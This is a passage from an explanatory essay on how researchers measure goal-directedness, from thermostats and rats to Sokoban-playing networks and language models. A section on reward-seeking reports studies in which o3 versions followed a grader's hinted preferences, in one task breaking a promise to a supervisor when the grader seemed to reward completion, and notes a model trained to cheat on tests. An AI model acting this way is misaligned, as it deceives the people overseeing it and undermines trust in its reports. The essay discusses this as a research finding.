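Leaving out a variable can also make a score misleadingly low. If we measured only whether the lights were on, a thermostat would score 0 even if it controlled the temperature perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness in a chosen set of variables, and they warn that finding no such evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

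The score also depends on which situations come up. If the room is cold 90% of the time, the stuck heater is right 90% of the time and scores about 0.37. In a month when the room is always cold, it scores 0.69, the same as the working thermostat, because the two behave differently only when the room is warm. In longer tasks, a system's choices affect which situations it meets, so two policies that differ only in their first action may go on to face different situations and get very different scores.

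### Measuring a system against its own abilities

A system that makes many mistakes can get a low score even if it is strongly directed at its goal. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a program had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. Its score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 when 10% of its moves were random to 0.20 when 50% were. From those scores alone, we couldn't tell a program that often failed to carry out its chosen moves from one that was less strongly directed at the goal.

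Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

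Everitt and colleagues gave models tasks involving simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well the model can measure, they gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well and stacked the two that seemed tallest.

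With three blocks, for example, a random pair would average 15 cm high and the best pair 16.25 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 16.2 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, it has gained 0.9 cm over random out of an expected 1.2 cm, so it scores 0.75.

Another task was to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, one action in five went wrong, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. A final task combined all of this with measuring.

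Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the measuring tasks was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, did not, and built a poor tower.

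The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain this. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to specification, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

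The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its abilities.

These scores concern only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The method also assumes that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. The results fit that assumption, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models are now old.

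The formula gives strange results for thermostats. A working thermostat uses all of its ability, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models. A stuck heater does no better than chance and couldn't do better, so its score would be zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues designed the measure for systems that can do more than they actually do, which excludes simple controllers.

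In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a full map of a maze and asked it to reach a marked square one step at a time. In the smallest mazes, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout.

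The model could also pursue a goal in stages. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A score based only on reaching the target would count these detours as errors without showing that most of the mistaken moves were towards the key.

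Many of the model's other mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze. Arghal and colleagues used the model's internal activity to estimate how it represented its own position, the walls and the target. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the maze reconstructed from these estimates.

### Whether the answer depends on the observer

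*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further than these warnings about variables. It argues that we can measure a system's agency only after choosing a reference frame, which means deciding where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting.

We make some of these choices in daily life. If a person is holding a stick, we may or may not count it as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. If we allow goals such as "set the temperature to 20°C", even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can have that goal. We may also say that a fixed policy, such as a thermostat or a frozen network, adapts whenever a new input changes its output, or that it never adapts because it always gives the same response to the same input.

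*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* offers a philosophical argument and leaves an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. But the thermostat calculation supports the paper's main claim, because changing only the utility function swapped the scores of the working thermostat and the stuck heater.

The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is harder to accept. Speed is relative to a frame too, but people who agree on the frame can measure a car's speed and get the same answer. Some frames are also more useful than others. A frame that includes the temperature of the house is useful for predicting whether the pipes will freeze, and in that frame the working thermostat is very different from a heater stuck off. One suggestion in the paper is to choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain.

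Frame-dependence doesn't support the rule of thumb either. For any choice of variables and utility functions, maximum entropy goal-directedness is the same for a hand-written controller and a trained network that have the same policy and face the same situations. Adding a system's history to the frame and counting only learned behaviour as goal-directed would assume what the rule of thumb is supposed to establish.

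### Whether behaviour can fix a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its examples involve goals that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good for reaching the black hole.

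MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 in both cases. This is reasonable if we treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, since a mouse ending up in a black hole gives us no reason to think it wanted to. But the missing cheese is a problem if we treat the score as a definition. Taylor's missing letter raises the same problem, because a person searching for the letter would score 0 for the goal of finding it.

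The objection about precision is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

In their cliff experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four and trained the program to reach any of them. Its goal-directedness score for that goal was 18.9. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted its behaviour, the score rose to about 35. The program always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares described its behaviour better than the goal it was trained on. If we had only the record of its behaviour, we would probably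 attribute the narrower goal to it.

They also proved a theorem that limits what we can learn about distant goals. If the comfort of a thermostat's owner depends only on the room's temperature, the thermostat can't score higher for the owner's comfort than for the temperature, so a record of its behaviour can never support the more distant goal over the nearer one. We also can't tell from a record whether the thermostat aims at a warm room or a warm reading unless the record includes a time when the room's temperature and the reading differed.

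Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure assumes a single agent. They imagine two mice that decide at the same moment where to go, each taking the other's decision into account. Each decision then depends on the other, which makes the calculation circular. Game theory offers ways to resolve this, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The circularity seems avoidable in practice, because real mice react to what the other mouse did a moment ago. The amount of calculation is a more lasting obstacle, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be impractical for large problems even with one agent.

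Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They are still open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, so their objection is narrower than their title suggests. A thermometer reading also depends on a model of how mercury expands, and we still use it to find out whether a room is cold. Similarly, the goals on the list may all be slightly wrong, but we can still find that one predicts a system's behaviour far better than chance and another does not.

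*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we may be unable to predict a system's behaviour in new conditions even if we know its goal and it pursues that goal perfectly. The paper imagines a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI knows exactly how often each works for its present patients, two fifths of whom have healthy blood pressure. A works for 40% of all patients and B for 60%, so it chooses B.

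Now suppose that every patient starts taking another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The AI might believe that A will then work for 20% of them and B for 80%, or it might believe that A will work for 80% and B for 40%. Both beliefs fit everything it has observed and done so far, but they lead to opposite choices.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that a record can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure. Of all the patients, 80% had healthy blood pressure and would recover with B, while only 30% had healthy blood pressure and would recover with A. The new drug changes the blood pressure of only the other 10%. Even if A worked for all of them and B for none, A would work for 40% of patients and B for 80%. An AI that wants its patients to recover and has learned these figures correctly will therefore not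 choose A.

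## Experiments that change what an action leads to

If two goals would have led to the same actions in every situation recorded so far, we can't tell from the record which one a system was pursuing. An experimenter can find out by creating a situation in which the two goals would lead to different actions. The simplest experiments change some quantity and check whether the system counteracts the change. Others change the effects of the system's own actions and check whether it starts to act differently.

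### Pushing on a quantity

William Powers, an American control theorist who began applying engineering ideas to psychology in the 1950s, thought that animals and people act to keep what they perceive at some preferred level. He proposed the test for the controlled variable as a way to find out what a system is keeping steady. The experimenter guesses at a quantity, works out how far a gentle disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the system's actions cancel most of the expected change, the guess was probably right. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, explains that if they don't, the guess was wrong and the experimenter makes another.

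A thermostat passes this test. If we locked the heating at a constant output, a fall of 10°C outside would eventually cool the room by about 10°C. With the thermostat connected, the room barely cools. The marble in a bowl fails the test. If we blow on it steadily, it comes to rest a little way up the side, where its weight balances the push, and it takes no action to correct the displacement.

Powers demonstrated the test with two knotted rubber bands. An experimenter holds one end, and a volunteer holds the other and secretly decides to keep the knot above a dot on the table. Whenever the experimenter pulls, the volunteer pulls the opposite way, so an onlooker might think the volunteer is copying the experimenter's hand. We can test this by giving the experimenter a band twice as stiff. A volunteer who is copying the hand will now let the knot drift, while one who is controlling the knot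 will stretch their own band twice as far as the experimenter's.

*Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, holds that a controlled variable can be identified only by disturbing it. It applies this even to the knee jerk. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, and the leg kicks because the muscle resists the stretch. If this is right, much of what looks like a fixed response to a stimulus is really control, but it also means that a very simple system can pass the test of having a variable disturbed and resisting the change.

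The test leaves the effects of the system's actions unchanged. A thermostat may offset the cooling from every draught only because someone connected it to a heater.

### Reversing the effect of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

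Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. A mouse that makes both switches is choosing directions because of where they lead.

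The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so one can apply the change to every trial and let the mouse learn from earlier trials before measuring its behavior. Similar interventions can separate ends from means. Suppose cheese appeared at random, regardless of where the mouse went. A mouse that wanted only cheese would no longer need to take the ice into account, while one that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would still adjust to the ice.

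If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on at 19°C, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. They say the same is generally true of policies learned by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Once such a policy is frozen, it also carries on as before when its actions start having different effects.

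Both systems meet the definition if we include the process that created them. Designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, and retraining in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. The thermostat and the frozen policy therefore get the same result whether or not we include that process, so the definition doesn't support the rule of thumb.

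Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would cut wider corks, so a cork together with its manufacturer passes too. But the cork isn't trying to keep the wine in. Its manufacturer does the adapting, as engineers do for a thermostat. For a learned policy, a training program does the adapting, using an update rule that people usually wrote by hand.

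The test can be too strict if it leaves out the process that created the system. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger placed chicks in a runway with a cup of food that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. Running towards the food drove it away, while walking away would soon have brought it to the chick. The chicks kept running after the food, even with practice. They failed much as the thermostat does with a reversed heater, yet it would be odd to deny that a hungry chick running after food has a goal. Failing to adapt to one strange reversal is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal, while adapting is stronger evidence that it has one.

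### Hand-written controllers that adapt

The thermostat fails because its designers made no provision for a reversed heater. Other designers have made such provisions.

The English psychiatrist Ross Ashby completed a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. If a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a switch in its unit stepped to the next of 25 settings, which changed how strongly and in which direction incoming currents pushed the magnet. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations of settings. They kept stepping until the machine reached a combination that brought the magnets back to the centre after a push.

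Ashby could reverse a connection between two units by hand, so that a current that had corrected errors now made them worse. The magnets swung out of range, the switches stepped, and the machine eventually settled on a combination of settings that worked with the reversed connection. So the homeostat adapts when its actions start having different effects, although Ashby specified all its parts. He took the values of the settings from a table of random numbers, but he fixed them when he built the machine, so they did not make its operation random. The homeostat did not store the combinations that had worked, so it had to search again when someone restored the old connection.

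The mathematician Roger Nussbaum found a smoother solution in 1983. Consider again a quantity x that should be 0 but drifts away faster the further off it is. A controller applies a correction u, and x changes at the rate

x′ = x + bu

Here b is either 1 or −1, and the controller has no information about which. If b is 1, the controller has to push against the error, but if b is −1, the same push makes the error grow. The control theorist Stephen Morse had conjectured that no smooth controller could manage without knowing the sign of b. Nussbaum showed that one could. A common version of his idea uses the rule

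u = k² cos(k) x, with k′ = x²

The number k starts at 0 and grows as long as there is any error. As it grows, cos(k) alternates between positive and negative, so the controller pushes one way and then the other, harder each time.

To see why this works, note that x²/2 changes at the rate (1 + bk² cos k)x², which equals (1 + bk² cos k)k′. If x starts at 1, adding up these changes gives

x²/2 = ½ + k + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k)

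If k grew without limit, the term bk² sin k would eventually become negative enough to outweigh the other terms on the right-hand side, whatever the sign of b. But the right-hand side equals x²/2, which can't be negative. So k has to level off, which it can do only if x goes to 0.

With b = 1, the error grows from 1 to about 2.3 before it shrinks to zero, and k levels off near 2.8. With b = −1, the controller takes longer to find the right direction, so the error reaches about 7.1 and k levels off near 6.1. If someone reverses b later and x moves away from 0 again, the same argument applies from the new starting point, though the swings become more violent because k never decreases. Few engineers would want those swings in a real machine, but two deterministic equations are enough to pass the test that the thermostat fails.

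Nussbaum's controller uses the same rule throughout to turn x and k into u, so someone could object that its policy never changes. But the relation between x and u changes as k does. Whether we call this adapting depends on whether we treat k as one of the controller's settings or as its memory.

### Adapting with frozen weights

The same question arises for a language model. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay fixed while people use it, so given the same text, it always gives the same probabilities for the next token. In that sense its policy never changes. But its context, the text it takes as input, grows as it works, and each new result can affect what it does next.

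Someone could secretly swap the effects of "north" and "south" in a text adventure that a model is playing. If the model starts typing "south" to go north after a few moves, it has adapted to a change in what its actions lead to, without needing any change to its weights. A coding agent does something similar when a command stops working and it finds another way to get the same result.

Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this kind of adaptation in 2016 with a much smaller network. They trained it on many bandit problems and then froze its weights. Given a new problem, the network tried the options and came to favour the better one. It kept track of the results only through its changing internal activity.

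Such systems pass the test when they can detect the change and their training has equipped them to handle it. Kenton and colleagues say only that a learned policy fails "in general", which leaves room for these exceptions. An image classifier that sees one picture at a time can't pass because, like the thermostat, it receives no evidence that its outputs now have different effects. Passing therefore depends on whether a system can use evidence about the effects of its actions, which both hand-written and learned systems can do.

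### Sorting around broken elements

A broken part can also change what an action leads to. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin studied this in programs that sort numbers. They gave each number its own copy of a simple rule, such as swapping places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order, instead of using one central procedure. They then made some numbers faulty, so that those numbers could no longer start a swap or could not move at all. The rules did not check whether a swap had succeeded.

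The lists still became largely sorted, and the distributed versions generally tolerated faults better than the usual centralised ones. Sometimes a list became less sorted before becoming more sorted. Zhang and colleagues called this delayed gratification and compared it to an animal moving away from its food to get around a barrier. In some of the algorithms, delayed gratification increased with the number of faulty elements, which they took as a sign that it was a response to obstacles rather than random wandering.

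The comparison is too generous, because a temporary fall in order can come from how we measure order. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. The only neighbours that can swap are 4 and 1, which gives 2, 1, 4, 3, where only one pair is in the right order. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4, where all three are. The score fell from 2 to 1 before rising to 3, although nothing was broken and each swap depended only on comparing two neighbours. If we instead count every pair in the wrong order, including numbers that aren't next to each other, the count falls steadily from 3 to 0, so there is no delay to explain.

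The increase with faulty elements needs a different explanation, but not necessarily one that involves a goal. A number that can't move changes which swaps are possible, and therefore how the score rises and falls, even if no other number responds to the fault. The sorting programs pass Powers's test because they put the list back in order when someone shuffles it. They fail the test in *Discovering Agents* because, if someone reversed the result of each comparison, they would sort the numbers into descending order and leave them that way.

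### Learned behaviour that has become a habit

Psychologists used similar interventions on animals long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) asked whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food that pressing brings, or because earlier rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger the movement.

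Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they made one of the foods repulsive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had pressed for, and for others it was the food given regardless. Finally, the researchers returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats whose lever food had become repulsive pressed less than the others.

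Withholding food in the last stage was essential. If pressing had still delivered the repulsive pellets, the rats could have stopped simply because pressing now had an unpleasant result. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food made them ill. The free food provided the comparison, because both groups had been ill after eating.

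In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that the effect could disappear with practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had become repulsive, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call the more practised behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the response regardless of what the result is now worth.

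Making food repulsive changes the value of the outcome, not what the action leads to. In 1980, Lynn Hammond changed what the action led to, using thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. When he made water equally likely whether or not they pressed, they pressed much less.

These results are a problem for the idea that learning from reward gives behaviour a goal. Rats trained for 100 presses and rats trained for 500 went through the same kind of learning, but only the first group acted as if the outcome mattered. Butlin counts a frozen DQN as an agent because its training assigned credit to actions for what they made possible later. A habit can have the same sort of history and still fail the devaluation test. He could reply that a habit has a goal because of how the animal acquired it, but then "having a goal" would no longer mean that the animal would stop if the outcome lost its value.

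Researchers have had trouble showing that practice has the same effect in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for one day to press buttons for snacks pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments, one of them closely based on Tricomi's, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to the value of the outcome. A later study across several laboratories also found no general effect of training length.

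A lack of time pressure may explain part of the difficulty. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, gave some of them four days of practice, and then changed the keys for some symbols. When people with long practice had to respond very quickly, they often pressed the old key. With a little more time, they pressed the new one. Practice had created a habit, but people could usually override it before it affected their response. An experiment that gives people time to think may therefore find only goal-directed behaviour, even if they have formed a habit.

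### Finding out what a trained model is pursuing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave a simple demonstration that a training record can mislead. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels made the program much less likely to run past it.

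In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to open chests with keys in levels where keys were scarce. In levels with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use. These programs had kept their skills but were not using them for what their designers had rewarded, which the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. They were using "goal" in a modest sense. In the coin game, moving the coin showed that reaching the right-hand end predicted the program's behaviour better than reaching the coin did. It didn't show whether the program would find another way to the right if its controls worked differently.

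The problem is harder with a language model, because it may know that its answers are being scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that is trying to help them. To distinguish the two models, the researchers have to give the model they are testing a reason to think that what the grader rewards conflicts with what users and developers want.

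They could describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, and sometimes that is enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. An apparently stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the method is unreliable because other models recognised such conflicts as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

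The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing what various parties prefer. In one copy of a model, the documents implied that the grader rewards one way of writing a piece of code while users prefer another. In a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never showed a model following anyone's preference, so they gave it nothing to imitate. The researchers then set both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used the first way:

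grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A large positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader. Describing two opposed parties was important because, in earlier trials that described only one, models often inferred that others probably liked the same style, so a change in style didn't show whose preference the model was following.

The design resembles Adams and Dickinson's. The rats were away from the lever when they learned that a food made them ill, and the models were not doing the coding tasks when they learned what the grader rewards. In both experiments, behaviour changed only if the subject combined the new information with what it had already learned about its actions.

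Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also tried it on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. That version's average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

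They then tested versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it later needed to finish the job. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The tendency to follow the grader also rose during training across coding tasks, while the gaps between parties other than the grader changed relatively little.

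The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. This is good evidence of sensitivity to consequences, which the thermostat with the reversed heater lacks. It is weaker evidence about what the model ultimately wants, because the measure doesn't distinguish following the grader for its own sake from following it to protect some other aim. The results also cover only a narrow range of tasks, and only versions of o3 from before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues say they can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured one party.

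The effect does not appear in every model trained by reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The post did not replicate the increase in reward-seeking. A single attempt on another model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the tendency comes from something more specific than learning from reward.

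### Which traits training favours

A tendency can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model is rewarded only for the quality of its answers. It thinks about its grader in 10% of them, and these earn an average reward of 0.8 while the others earn 0.6. A simplified form of training multiplies the probability of each answer by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After one round, the model thinks about its grader in 0.08/0.62, or about 13%, of its answers. After eight rounds, it does so in more than half.

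Biologists describe changes of this kind with the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproduction. In a small simulated policy, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, even though the reward formula didn't include them. A trait that no available action displayed could not spread.

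Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments about why the trait spread. The aim is to identify the pressures that make unwanted traits more common so developers can address them.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A policy can earn high reward without any notion of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a table is less useful when there are many different environments, but skill at working out what a grader will reward may carry over between them. In the model, reward-seeking needs more varied training to become dominant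 if it is rarer at the start.

This depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over to new environments at least as well as task-specific skills. The toy model also treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, so getting better at a task never helps a reward-seeking model do it. The post describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. One reader added that the model leaves out how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking only works on top of ordinary task skills, improving those skills directly might be more effective in training.

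## Evidence from inside programs and trained networks

In behavioural experiments, researchers infer a system's goal from what it does. With a program or a trained network, they can also examine its internal states. On the mechanistic view, a system has a goal if one of these states stands for an outcome and helps select actions that produce that outcome. Okasha favours this kind of internal state as the feature that goal-directed processes might share.

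Both halves of the condition matter. A programmer's comment saying that the code should keep the room warm stands for an outcome, but deleting it would not change what the program does, because the computer ignores comments. A thermostat's dial comes closer to meeting the condition, because turning it changes when the heating comes on.

### Programs with a readable goal

Many hand-written programs clearly meet the condition. One is A* (pronounced "A star"), a route-finding method from 1968. Suppose a robot stands on a grid four squares wide and two squares high. It starts in the bottom left corner, at (1, 1), and a wall fills the square (3, 1). The program contains the line

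goal = (4, 1)

For each square it considers, the program adds the number of steps needed to reach it and the number that would then remain to the goal if there were no walls. It always continues from the square with the lowest total, and if two squares tie, it takes the one nearer the goal.

| Square | Steps so far | Steps left, ignoring walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
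| (2, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The search goes over the wall and never has to continue from (1, 2), so the robot's first move is to the right. If we change the line to goal = (1, 2), the same program sends the robot up instead.

If we wall off the goal completely, the program tries every square it can reach and reports that there is no route. The program still contains the line naming the goal, so the mechanistic view can account for cases like Taylor's missing letter.

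STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, represents its goals as sentences that should become true, such as "the box is in room 2". Each action comes with a list of what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. Pushing the box through the door would put it in room 2, but the robot has to be next to the box first, so getting next to the box becomes an intermediate goal. Anyone can print and read these intermediate goals.

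Deep Blue's program defined checkmate, but its search usually couldn't reach the end of the game, so it chose moves by scoring the positions it did reach on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. The score was its engineers' estimate of who was winning. So even in a hand-written program, the quantity used to select actions can differ from the outcome people wanted.

Other programs reach an outcome without storing anything that represents it. A robot can get out of a maze from anywhere inside by keeping its right hand on the wall, as long as every wall connects to the outer wall. At each junction it turns right if it can, goes straight if it can't turn right, and turns left or back if it can do neither. Nothing in the program refers to the exit, so we couldn't make the robot stop at a particular dead end by editing a stored goal. We would have to add code that recognised the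 dead end.

A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a blog post about whether goals require a model of the world, says that this maze solver still seems somewhat goal-directed. Nagel's definition supports this, because the robot gets out wherever it starts. On the mechanistic view, only whoever chose the rule has the goal. That view also distinguishes between systems that behave identically, such as a noughts-and-crosses program that searches for its moves and one that looks up the same moves in a table like Block's.

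Another participant in the discussion suggests that a hard-coded wall-follower needs no model, but a system that learned the rule presumably inferred it from a learned model of mazes. This is close to the rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed to be true. A program rewarded for reaching exits could learn to turn right simply because doing so kept earning rewards.

### Plans in a network that learned Sokoban

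Some learned systems have something like a stored goal. The best evidence comes from systems trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play the box-pushing game Sokoban using only reward. They gave it no search procedure and no model of how the game works. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes but did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which left the board unchanged but let the network keep computing, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

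Guez and colleagues took these as signs of planning and deliberately did not consider how the network worked internally. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a retrained version of the network, the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones.

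Extra time might help for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

Each layer of this network stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe, which takes weighted sums of those numbers, to predict which way the network would next push a box from that square, if at all. The probe did far better than a similar one given only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed the answer.

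The probe's outputs formed paths from boxes to targets when the researchers drew them on the board. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network kept computing. In some levels, a longer path replaced an earlier one that ran along a blocked route. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples like this, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network forms plans.

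Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They altered the network's internal numbers by adding the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. The network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials when the routes were for the player to walk, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% when the routes were for a box. Random patterns of similar size worked in about a third of trials at most.

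Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, or channels, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%.

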